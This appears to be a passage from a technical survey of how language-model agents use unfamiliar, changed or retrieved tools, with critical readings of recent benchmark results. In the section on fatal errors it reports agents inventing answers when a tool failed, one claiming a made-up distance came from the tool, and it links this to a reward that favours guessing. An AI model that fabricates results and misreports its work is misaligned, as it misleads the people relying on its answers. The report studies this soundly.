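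GenTool's tests score a single tool call without running it, so they would not show whether a model notices that a currency converter adds a fee, or whether it recovers when the converter rejects a weekend date.

### Trying a tool before relying on it

A trial call can show a model what a tool's description leaves out. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaster, which trains models to test tools before starting a task. With the currency converter, for example, a model trained this way might discover the weekend error before processing the real receipts.

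The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers instruct a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to test the tools on sample inputs, then do the task and correct its mistakes. They keep only the transcripts in which it succeeds and shows this behaviour, and the smaller model learns to imitate them. This stage uses 1,500 requests.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 800 more requests. The model attempts each request four times. An attempt earns 1 point for following the required format and 1 if another language model judges its answer correct. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If the four attempts earn 2, 1, 1 and 0 points, the average is 1, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the last less likely.

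All the training requests came from ToolBench, a large collection of real web services. The researchers tested the models on StableToolBench, which draws on the same collection, and on two test sets from other sources. TMDB requires calls to a film database, and ToolHop contains questions that need several tools in succession. The table gives success rates in per cent. FTRL is an earlier reinforcement-learning method, and "imitation" means training on DeepSeek's successful transcripts without ToolMaster's method.

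| Model and training | StableToolBench | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no further training | 60.2 | 80 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 43.4 | 69 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 53.8 | 65 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FTRL | 58.4 | 56 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolMaster | 66.4 | 86 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 47.6 | 79 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 59.1 | 70 | 43.7 |
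| Qwen3-8B, FTRL | 59.3 | 81 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolMaster | 66.3 | 82 | 45.0 |

Imitation training made both models better at tasks like those in ToolBench but worse at tasks using the film database. Training on tool use can therefore make a model worse at using tools from outside the training collection, and testing only on that collection would not reveal this.

ToolMaster improved both models on all three tests, but on the two outside sets the newer model, Qwen3-8B, gained an average of only 4.7 points, compared with 18.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. On TMDB, Qwen3-8B's lead over FTRL was one point, which may amount to a single question. Perhaps newer models already have much of the skill that ToolMaster teaches.

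Trial calls also account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers left both the trials and the self-correction out of the example transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.5 per cent on StableToolBench instead of 66.4. Trials and self-correction together therefore contributed about 5 of the 23 points the model gained on that benchmark.

Trials did make a difference with unfamiliar tools. Gao and colleagues grouped ToolHop's tools by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. On questions that needed tools from every group, the model trained without trials called familiar tools more often than unfamiliar ones, while ToolMaster called tools from each group about equally often. ToolMaster's advantage was also larger on questions that involved unfamiliar tools.

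In this report's terms, this is adaptation rather than zero-shot use, because the model practises before the real task. Practice takes time, and Gao and colleagues warn that trial calls are unsafe with tools that have side effects, such as changing data. They recommend strict safeguards or an isolated test environment. The reward makes the problem worse because it depends only on format and correctness, so a model that deletes a record while testing a tool is not penalised if its final answer is right.

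### Choosing among changing sets of tools

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning or handling new ones. Fang, Mayer and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to tool selection in *MetaToolAgent*. They designed 155 tools for 7 areas: office work, operating systems, software development, education, daily life, connected devices and mobile apps. GPT-4 wrote requests for these tools, and people checked them, giving 9,377 examples.

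The formal version has two levels. The inner level finds the weights θ*(φ) that work best on known tools, starting from settings φ. The outer level chooses φ so that the resulting model has the lowest expected error on new tasks:

min_φ E[L_test(θ*(φ))]

The published training steps are simpler. The software picks a request, such as "convert this file to PDF", and places the correct tool among randomly chosen ones. It repeats this several times with different tools, then adjusts the model's weights on all the resulting tasks together. This looks close to ordinary fine-tuning in which each request appears with several sets of competing tools. Like GenTool's pairs, the changing sets discourage the model from learning a fixed response.

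Fang and colleagues tested four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters: ChatGLM3, Chinese-Alpaca-2, Qwen1.5 and Baichuan2. The table shows scores averaged across the four models, in per cent.

| Test | Direct prompt | Fine-tuning | MetaToolAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing tools from all areas | 37.6 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
| Competing tools from the same area | 34.0 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| API-Bench | 43.1 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
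| ToolAlpaca | 45.5 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning. MetaToolAgent's method adds about 4 points when the competing tools are similar and roughly 1 point or less elsewhere. In 3 of the 16 comparisons behind these averages, ordinary fine-tuning did better. Two prompting methods that have the model reason step by step usually helped, but scored far below fine-tuning.

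Fang and colleagues claim that the method generalises better to unseen tools, but they don't say which of the 155 tools, if any, they left out of training. API-Bench and ToolAlpaca are public collections made by others, but the method's average lead on them is small. The results are therefore better evidence about telling similar tools apart than about using new ones. Like GenTool, MetaToolAgent tests only the first step, and it doesn't even score the arguments of the call.

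### The same tool in a new subject

A model may also need to use a familiar tool for an unfamiliar purpose. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which runs Python programs and returns the output. The model gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it could also gain or lose a point for the format of its calls.

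The researchers then let the models use the interpreter on questions from other subjects. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of general questions.

| Condition | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| No interpreter, no tool training | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| Interpreter, no tool training | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Interpreter, trained on mathematics | 53.2 | 62.0 |

Adding the interpreter without training the models to use it lowered accuracy by 5 or 6 points, because they had not learned to ignore it when it didn't help. After training with the interpreter on mathematics alone, they did better in other subjects than they had without the tool. Models that other groups had trained on mathematics with an interpreter also improved, and the smaller ones averaged 48.9 to 52.1 per cent.

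But it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better tool use. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might also improve general reasoning, which would help with physics or business questions even if the model never ran a program. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same problems without the interpreter. Chen and colleagues did find that their trained model used the interpreter over more turns in all five subjects they examined, which suggests that the habit of using it carried over to some extent.

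Being able to use a tool doesn't give a model knowledge of the subject. In the paper's chemistry example, the model has to find the pressure of nitric oxide in a gas mixture at equilibrium, given a constant of 0.060. Its program gives about 37 torr, which fits the constant only if the constant is in torr. Such constants normally refer to atmospheres or bar, which would make the pressure about 264 torr. The interpreter ran the program correctly but could not detect that the model had apparently chosen the wrong unit.

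### Simulated tools as training material

Reinforcement learning can require millions of tool calls, but real services are slow, charge for use and limit requests. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these services with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model receives a tool's description and a call, then generates a plausible reply, or an error message if the call is faulty.

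To train the simulator, Ren and colleagues collected over 20,000 tool descriptions from 300 fields, many written by a language model. They then generated example calls and replies and checked them for format, logic and sense. Some examples cover several turns, so the simulator learns to keep its replies consistent. A larger model judged 89.4 per cent of the simulator's outputs acceptable, averaged over single calls, longer exchanges and faulty calls.

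The researchers trained one agent with a real web search service and another with simulated search results, then tested both with the real service. Both agents scored 0.328 before training. The agent trained with real search reached 0.424, and the one trained with simulated search reached 0.417 in about a sixth of the training time. However, the simulator received the correct answer to each training question, so it could include that answer in the search results. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, and the simulated results may be more helpful than those of a real search engine.

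The simulator did worse with a tool it had not been trained on. Ren and colleagues removed every tool whose description closely resembled that of a document-retrieval tool from the simulator's training data, then had the simulator imitate that tool. The agent's accuracy rose to 0.34 by step 40 but later collapsed, which the researchers attribute to accumulating errors. Another agent trained with simulated replies for 30 steps and the real tool for 70. It reached roughly 0.41, about the same accuracy as an agent that used the real tool throughout, but saved only about 15 per cent of the time.

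In each of these experiments, the agent trained and was tested on the same tool. The "unseen" tool was new to the simulator, but the agent practised with it, or with an imitation of it, from the start. Ren and colleagues did not test whether practising with thousands of simulated tools helps an agent use an unfamiliar real one, although such practice would be the most direct way to use their collection to improve generalisation.

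A simulator could also make trial calls safe, since a simulated payment moves no money. But it can predict an unfamiliar tool's behaviour only from the description. If the currency converter's description omits that the real service returns an error at weekends, the simulator will probably return a rate for Saturday, and the agent won't learn about the error. Trial calls are most useful for finding such undocumented behaviour.

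### What "unseen" means

The methods above deal with different kinds of novelty. The smallest is a new name. If `convert_currency` is renamed `fx_quote` and works as before, a model that reads the description has little to learn beyond the new name. A high score on such a test shows that the model has not merely memorised names.

A tool with a new function is harder for a model to use. If the finance department adds a tool that calculates customs duty, the model has to work out when duty applies and which details of a purchase matter. GenTool's stronger tools also have new functions, but they extend weaker tools that the model may already know, so they are closer to a converter that also reports fees than to the customs duty tool.

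A new domain changes the subject of the questions, but not necessarily the tools. Chen and colleagues changed the questions and kept the same tool, while ToolMaster's test on TMDB involved both a new subject and a new set of tools. A high score on the first kind of test doesn't imply a high score on the second.

A tool can also be new in how a model has to interact with it. Most of the tools above take a call and return a reply. A slow currency converter might instead return a job number and require a second call a minute later. A model that expects an immediate result might treat the job number as an amount in euros. None of these studies tested this kind of novelty separately, although it seems likely to matter for agents that connect to many services.

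### Tools met in pretraining

A tool that is absent from a model's tool training may still be familiar from pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from huge collections of public text.

GPT-4's results in the Gorilla experiment show how large this effect can be. Without documentation, GPT-4 wrote the correct call for 38.7 per cent of the Torch Hub requests and GPT-3.5 did so for 48.4 per cent, while LLaMA-7B wrote none correctly. A correct call must name an exact software collection and an exact model, which would be hard to guess. A test that gave GPT-4 the documentation and counted all its correct calls as zero-shot use would therefore have overstated how much it learned from reading.

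The same problem affects the film database in the ToolMaster experiments. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 79 per cent of those requests before Gao and colleagues trained it. It may have succeeded by using the descriptions well, but its pretraining data may also have included the database's public documentation, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could estimate the effect by running each test twice, with and without the tool descriptions. If a model makes 80 per cent of calls correctly with a description and 30 per cent without one, up to 30 of the 80 points may come from memory or lucky guesses. They could also use tools released after the model's training data ends, as Hsieh and colleagues did with new image models. Invented tools, such as those in GenTool and MetaToolAgent, avoid exact matches with the training data, but GPT-4o based GenTool's tools on existing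 ones, so their functions are probably familiar to the model.

Familiarity with a tool helps an agent as long as the tool still works as it did in the pretraining text. A company's own payment system has no public documentation, so an agent has to rely on the tool description and perhaps on trial calls. Scores on public tools probably overstate how well the agent would handle such a system.

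## What breaks when familiar tools change

A tool can also change after an agent has learned to use it. The finance department might rename its currency converter, give the old name to a tool that calculates fees, or shut the converter down. An agent that reads the tools' current descriptions and replies can adjust, but one that relies on names may keep trying to call the converter it was trained on.

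### The OpenAgent experiments

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, in different ways, then changed their tools, the requests they were given and the replies they received. They call this setting OpenAgent. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct transcripts for 800 steps. The other learned by reinforcement learning for 280 steps, with a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format.

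The agent has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. `search_map_coordinates` turns a place's name into coordinates, `find_contact_at_coords` turns coordinates into a phone number, and `caller_id_lookup` turns a phone number back into a name. To find a named place's phone number, the agent has to call the first tool, then the second. Other tools give districts, distances and ticket prices. Random strings replace the real names and numbers, so the model can't answer from memory. There are 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions about different places, and each question takes one to six steps.

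The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Where a test changed one tool at a time, the figures are for the tool that gives adult ticket prices.

| Change | No further training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Familiar name, old use now forbidden | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Name replaced by a random code | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
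| Reply redirects to another tool | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Empty reply | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Order of dependence reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Questions and tools moved to medicine | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Both trained models outperformed the untrained one in every row, so training taught them something that still helps when the tools change. Two format changes, one to a keyword in the call and one to the layout of replies, had almost no effect on either trained model.

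### Going by the name

In the first test, `get_adult_cost_by_name` kept its name but was now described as calculating service fees only. Another tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, now gave the ticket price. The imitation-trained model lost half its normal score and the reinforcement-trained model lost 30 per cent. These scores cover all 880 questions, including many that don't involve ticket prices, so the failure rate on the affected questions was probably higher.

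Reading the new description did not always help. In another version of the test, the distance tool's description said that the tool returned only the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. In one failed run, the model called the tool with the coordinates of those two cities and reported the result as the distance between two other places.

Replacing a tool's name with a code such as `tool_r6t7` leaves the model only the description to go by. When Lv and colleagues did this to three tools, the imitation-trained model lost more of its score than the reinforcement-trained one in every case. A small change could also lower the imitation-trained model's score. When `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, it fell from 82.3 to 66.9 per cent, while the reinforcement-trained model's score hardly changed. Similar small changes to two other tools did no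 harm, so the effect depends on the tool.

Lv and colleagues say that robustness declines as training continues. Their figures support this for reinforcement learning, where the drop in score on the forbidden-tool test grew from 18 per cent of the normal score at step 40 to 30 per cent at step 280. With imitation, however, the drop grew from 30 per cent before any training to 68 per cent at step 200, then shrank to 50 per cent at step 800.

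### Ignoring the reply

Many services use error messages to announce changes. In one test, a tool returned a message saying that it was unavailable and naming another tool to use instead. The model trained by reinforcement learning nearly always switched, while the model trained by imitation often carried on as if the call had worked.

In a related test, the distance tool returned an error message giving 3 as the new required value for its `mode` setting. The reinforcement-trained model repeated the call with that value. The imitation-trained model interpreted the change to mean that one place was now the "main point" and the other a "sub-point", and looked up an unrelated phone number. Lv and colleagues suggest that the cause is its training transcripts, in which every call succeeds, so the model can imitate the next action without using the tool's reply.

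The imitation-trained model also had trouble with a changed rule. The ticket tools return a discounted price, and the agent has to work out the original. During training, the discounted price was 0.5 times the original for adults and 0.2 times for children, but in the test the multiplier was 0.1. In one transcript the model wrote 18.8 / 0.1 = 94. The correct answer is 188, and 94 is the result of dividing by 0.2, the child multiplier from training.

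When Lv and colleagues added tools that did two steps at once, such as finding a phone number directly from a name, neither model made these errors or lost much accuracy. But the reinforcement-trained model called the new tools at least six times as often as the imitation-trained model, which mostly kept doing the two steps separately.

Reinforcement learning helped much less when the reply was vague. When the ticket tool returned nothing, both models scored about 45 per cent below their normal level, even though a working alternative was available. The agent has to infer from an empty reply that something has gone wrong, and it gets no hint about what to do next.

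### When the order reverses

Lv and colleagues also reversed the links between names, coordinates and phone numbers, and documented the change. A name now led to a phone number, and the phone number led to coordinates, so an agent that needed the coordinates of a named place had to make two calls instead of one.

Both models lost slightly more than half their normal scores. According to Lv and colleagues, they often acted as if the old links still existed, although the descriptions stated the new order. Adapting to a renamed tool means changing one call, but here the agent has to plan the whole sequence again. (The imitation-trained model had scored only 15 per cent at step 600, so its near tie with the other model at the end of training may be partly luck.)

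*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, claims that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Lv and colleagues note that the paper did not examine tool use. In their own tests, the claim holds for new names, explicit instructions in replies and the move to medicine. It doesn't hold for empty replies or the reversed order, where the RL and SFT models lost about the same share of their scores. When Lv and colleagues surrounded the request with polite small talk, the RL model did worse than the SFT model.

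### Inventing an answer after a fatal error

In the last main test, a tool the agent needed returned an error and no other tool could replace it. The correct response was to say the question could not be answered.

The imitation-trained model refused in only 0.2 per cent of such cases. In one transcript, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable. The model then gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres and wrote that it had calculated this with the tool.

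The reinforcement-trained model usually noticed the failure. In the same situation, it wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise", and submitted 10,000 as its answer. In other runs it refused to answer, but Lv and colleagues describe its refusals as limited too.

Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Every training question had an answer, so refusal was never required. A refusal or a wrong guess could earn at most the 0.2 for format, while a correct guess earned the full 1. The reward therefore slightly favoured guessing over refusing. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning.

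An invented answer is worse than an error message for the person relying on the agent. If the currency converter fails and the agent stops, someone in finance will notice, but if the agent fills in a believable amount, the report looks complete. The problem at least appeared in the reinforcement-trained model's working, where a person or a program could find it, but the answer field contained only a number.

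To test whether the artificial setting caused these failures, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap, retrained both models, and found the same patterns.

### Training on disturbed transcripts

The proposed remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, adds things that go wrong to the transcripts the model imitates. By default, 30 per cent of the training data consists of disturbed transcripts, of three kinds:

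- **Changed replies.** A tool's reply is replaced by, for example, a redirection to another tool, and the transcript continues with the right correction.
- **Fatal errors.** A tool fails with no alternative, and the transcript ends with a refusal.
- **Reworded tools.** Another model rewrites the tools' names and documentation.

The next table gives the results after 800 steps. The first three columns show the change in accuracy as a percentage of the normal score, so −50.4 means that accuracy fell by about half, or 41.5 percentage points. The last column shows how often the model refused after a fatal error.

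| Training | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Changed replies only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Training on one kind of disturbance mostly fixes the matching weakness. Training with changed replies nearly removes the loss from redirection but hardly teaches the model to refuse, so recovering from an error and recognising a dead end seem to be separate skills. Training with reworded tools helps with both the forbidden tool and the reversed order, presumably because both require the model to read descriptions.

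The redirection and reversed-order columns are less certain than the others because the summary doesn't match the paper's detailed results. For ordinary imitation, those results imply a loss of at most 41 per cent after redirection and a loss of 52 per cent after the reversal.

The jump in refusals from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent is less surprising given that the model had seen no refusals before and the new transcripts contain exactly the situation in the test. Its accuracy on the other tests stayed close to normal, so it did not learn to refuse everything. But the result doesn't show that the model would recognise other unanswerable questions, such as one that leaves out the name of the place.

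Lv and colleagues tested the remedy only with imitation learning, on one small model and 12 simple tools. The model trained with reinforcement learning identified the error but guessed anyway, so it might need a different reward as well as different examples.

### Making the model treat equivalent tools alike

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tried a remedy with both kinds of training. They point out that when names never change, a model that reads descriptions makes the same calls and earns the same reward as one that relies on names. Ordinary training therefore does not favour reading descriptions.

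Their method replaces every tool name with a neutral one such as `function_01`. It then shows the model each training request with two versions of the tool list. The second version has different neutral names in a different order, plus an inferior copy of each tool, labelled as slower or out of date, for example. Because the researchers made both lists, they know which tools correspond. Training adds a penalty for treating them differently:

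D = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)), with the sum taken over all tools and the option of calling none

where q(a) is the probability of choosing tool a from the first list and p(a) is the probability of choosing its counterpart from the second. Suppose the model calls the weather tool with probability 0.9 when it has the first list and 0.6 when it has the second, and otherwise calls nothing. The penalty is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities were the same, it would be zero.

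Tajdini and colleagues tested models on changes that had not occurred in training, such as typing errors and a cheaper equivalent tool appearing under a new name. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent.

| Training | Unchanged tools | Average after changes |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.7 | 33.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 40.6 |
| With neutral names and varied tool lists | 74.0 | 54.2 |
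| With the penalty as well | 74.9 | 56.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both scores but widened the gap between them from 29.8 to 32.7 points. Most of the later improvement came from the neutral names and varied lists, and the penalty added about two points. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had a gap of only 10.2 points before this training, and the full method reduced it to 4.2. In longer conversations with a simulated customer, though, that model scored higher with ordinary reinforcement learning than with the full method, whether or not the tools had changed.

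The method also needs software that replaces action names with neutral ones while the agent works. When the researchers swapped the names of two actions, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched, an agent trained with the method scored zero if it saw the swapped names directly.

Some approaches leave the model unchanged. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies software that checks and repairs a call after the model has written it. It also describes AutoGuard, which compares versions of a service's description and flags any changes. A company could use such a comparison to hold back a changed tool until someone has read the new description.

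### Larger models

Larger models can also fail when their tools are renamed. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 simulated environments without changing the descriptions or the tasks. They tested AgentLM, a family of agents trained to imitate transcripts from some of these environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 50.2 with the original names, 2.33 with synonyms and 0 with meaningless symbols. The 7-billion-parameter version's score also collapsed. In a database task, the smaller version did slightly better after the renaming, while the larger one fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms.

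AgentLM is built on Llama 2, a model from 2023, but Gu and colleagues also trained newer models. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, imitation training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names but lowered it from 49 to 44 with synonyms. Testing with only the original names would have shown a modest gain and missed the decline. In other environments, trained models scored lower when the names changed but still did better than untrained ones.

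Models without this narrow training, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, mostly kept their scores. The exception was WebShop, where GPT-5-mini scored 34.2 with synonyms, close to its normal 36.2, but only 1.25 with meaningless symbols.

Tools also change in ways other than renaming. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 22 kinds of disturbance taken from reported software faults and earlier research. Typing errors and reworded descriptions reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Temporary failures, such as a timeout on the first call, reduced it by roughly 30 per cent, and misleading information about a tool's speed or cost by roughly 40 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that increasing model size alone does not eliminate these losses.

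The weakness persists in larger models, at least up to 70 billion parameters, for agents trained by imitation on a fixed set of names. There is much less evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because the only closed model in AgentRobustBench is o4-mini and the most recent model in the renaming tests is GPT-5-mini. Frontier developers probably train on a far wider range of tools, which ought to reduce reliance on particular names. But this may not stop a model from guessing after a fatal error, since a reward for finished answers can encourage guessing however varied the tools are.

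### Unfamiliar applications

An agent can make similar mistakes in an application it has never used. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5-mini in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email and shopping. An agent asked to delete a payment card from every application deleted it from one and assumed no other application had stored it.

The researchers took 30 failed runs from AppWorld and 30 from ALFWorld and sorted them by cause.

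| Cause | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information it needed | 11 | 8 |
| It had the information but acted against it | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |

The failure in the second row resembles the imitation-trained model's failure to use redirections, although no tool had changed in this case. A longer or clearer tool description would not have prevented these failures, because the agent already had the facts.

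ACCORD adds a check before every action that changes something, such as placing an order. A second agent pauses the action and searches the record of the run for relevant facts. It can look up missing facts but can't change anything itself. If an order contains items the user didn't ask for, it rejects the order and shows the first agent the basket's contents. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0 to 62.6 per cent without any training. Jiang and colleagues report that a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gained 10.8 points, so it evidently also acted on unchecked assumptions.

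The check would probably help an agent whose tools have changed, since it compares each action with what the application currently returns. It might not catch an invented answer, because an agent that makes up a distance and reports it to the user changes nothing in the application and may never trigger the check.

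## Finding the right tool in a large catalogue

An agent with three tools can receive all their descriptions in its prompt. If a company connects it to three thousand, software has to pick out the few that suit the task, a step researchers call tool retrieval. The catalogue may belong to the company or be public. *MCPDisCo* (2026) describes several public catalogues, including the official MCP Registry and Smithery, a searchable directory that also helps developers connect an agent to the servers it lists.

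### What a long list of tools costs

Language models process text as tokens, or words and pieces of words. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the descriptions of 58 tools from five common servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The messaging service Slack accounts for 21,000 of these with only 11 tools. In *MCP-Zero*, Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025) collected 2,797 tools from public MCP servers with descriptions totalling 248,100 tokens, or about 89 per tool, compared with about 950 in Anthropic's example.

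Repeating the same list in every request costs less than these figures suggest. According to Microsoft's *Tool search*, text that the provider has stored from an earlier request is roughly 90 per cent cheaper. But the model still has to choose from the whole list.

Long lists also lead to mistakes. Anthropic says that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. In its current documentation, Anthropic says that tool selection gets worse beyond 30 to 50 loaded tools.

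The effect of offering more tools depends on the model. Fei and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly for 97.6 per cent of single requests when it had only the tools from the relevant subject area, but for 69.2 per cent when it had all 48 tools. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell much less, from 98.1 per cent with the smaller set to 94.7 per cent with all the tools.

### Loading tools on demand

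The usual remedy is to load tool descriptions only when the agent needs them. Suppose the currency converter is one of 1,000 tools in the company's catalogue, and the expense agent comes to a receipt in kroner.

1. The host puts a search tool in the prompt, along with a few tools that the agent uses constantly.
2. The model calls the search tool with a query such as "convert currency at a past date".
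3. The search software compares the query with the catalogue and loads the full descriptions of the best matches. Anthropic's version loads up to five by default.
4. The model reads the descriptions and calls `convert_currency`.

In Anthropic's example, having the agent search for tools instead of loading them all at the start reduces the starting prompt and tool descriptions from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Loaded tools stay available until the software condenses the conversation to save space, after which the agent has to search again. Each search adds a round trip, so Anthropic says loading all the tools at the start is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten.

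Microsoft's version keeps a second tool, `call_tool`, in the prompt. Many applications block calls to tools that were missing from the original list, so the model passes `call_tool` the name and arguments of the tool it has found. If a checkpoint reads only the name of the called tool, that name would presumably always be `call_tool`, so people would have to set limits on individual tools inside Microsoft's software.

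Permissions can also be very broad. An example in Anthropic's documentation connects an agent to a server with many tools and approves them all in advance with a wildcard, a symbol that matches any name. The wildcard would presumably also cover any tool the server adds later.

### Keywords, meanings and the model's own request

Keyword search looks for the query's words in the tools' names and descriptions. BM25, a standard method, gives a tool a higher score for each word that matches, and rare words count for more, so "currency" would add more than "get". The method fails when the query and the description use different words. Microsoft gives the example of `execute_query`, a database tool that users may need when they ask for a "dashboard" or "analytics".

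Microsoft therefore lets developers add search words that the model never receives. It reports that such tuning improved the rate at which search found the right tool by about 56 per cent. End-to-end accuracy also improved, but remained about 4 per cent lower than when every tool was loaded.

Embedding search compares meanings. A neural network turns the query and each description into vectors, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine,

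cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

where q is the query's vector and t is the tool's. In two dimensions, a query at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a converter at (0.6, 0.8) and of 0 to a calendar at (−0.6, 0.8). Real systems use many more dimensions, often over a thousand.

*Dynamic ReAct* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of failed tool searches. One user asked for a list of the unsubscribe links in their inbox, but the search returned tools that list people who have unsubscribed from marketing campaigns. Another wanted to monitor Twitter messages and rank them in Google Sheets, but the search returned only Twitter tools. When the model wrote a separate query for each part of the request, it found tools for both Twitter and Google Sheets.

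In MCP-Zero, the system built by Fei and colleagues, the model also writes the query. Its request names the kind of server it wants and the operation it needs. The software uses embeddings to find suitable servers, then ranks their tools by

score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

where s_server and s_tool are the two similarities. A tool with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.32, while one with 0.65 for both scores 0.27. The formula thus favours a very good match on one count over a moderate match on both. If the results don't suit the task, the model can reword its request and search again.

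The table shows the percentage of times each method picked the right tool from the 48. Because these tools aren't grouped by server, the test used only s_tool.

| Conversation | Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Search with the user's words | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Single request | All tools in the prompt | 69.2 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Single request | Search with the model's request | 95.2 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
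| Several turns | Search with the user's words | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Several turns | All tools in the prompt | 60.2 | 93.0 | 92.5 |
| Several turns | Search with the model's request | 90.3 | 92.5 | 94.6 |

Searching with a request written by the model beat searching with the user's words by 24 to 30 points. One likely reason is that a user may write only "the same for Friday, please", while the model can use the rest of the conversation. For GPT-4.1, searching was about as accurate as loading all the tools, so the main benefit was a shorter prompt. On single requests, the tool-related text averaged 111 tokens instead of about 6,300.

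The model can also write a misleading query. In one case reported by Gaurav and colleagues, the query was "filter promotional emails", and half of the eight results shown were tools for managing Gmail's automatic filters. In another case, an agent had to compare project-management software. It loaded tools for Airtable and Coda, two services for storing tables, although the user hadn't asked to save anything there.

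### How errors multiply

If the search finds the right tool 90 per cent of the time and the call then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a step succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that five such steps all succeed is 0.81⁵, or about 35 per cent. If the search finds the right tool only 60 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 0.54⁵, or about 5 per cent. With a perfect search it would still be only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, because the calls can fail.

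This calculation assumes that every step needs a new search, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If the same tool serves all five steps, one search is enough and the probability is 0.9 × 0.9⁵, or 53 per cent. If the agent instead searches for a tool at each step and tries once more after a failed search, it would find the tool 99 per cent of the time if the two searches were independent, and the probability for five steps would be 56 per cent. The searches are unlikely to be independent, because a poor tool description can make both fail.

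### How often search finds the right tool

In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested embedding search on 140 queries and 121 tools from five MCP servers. The top three results included at least one relevant tool for 97.1 per cent of the queries, but on average they included only 59.6 per cent of the relevant tools. The top ten included 90.6 per cent. If a task needs one tool to read files and another to post messages, finding only one of them counts towards the 97.1 per cent but may not be enough to finish the task.

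Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the top result was relevant for 92.1 per cent of queries by one measure and 85.0 per cent by another, although its definitions make these the same quantity. It reports the same 99.6 per cent saving in tokens whether the search returns one tool or ten, yet ten of the 121 tool descriptions should use about 8 per cent of the original tokens. The paper also claims that the model calls tools more accurately when it has fewer of them, but it reports measurements only of the search.

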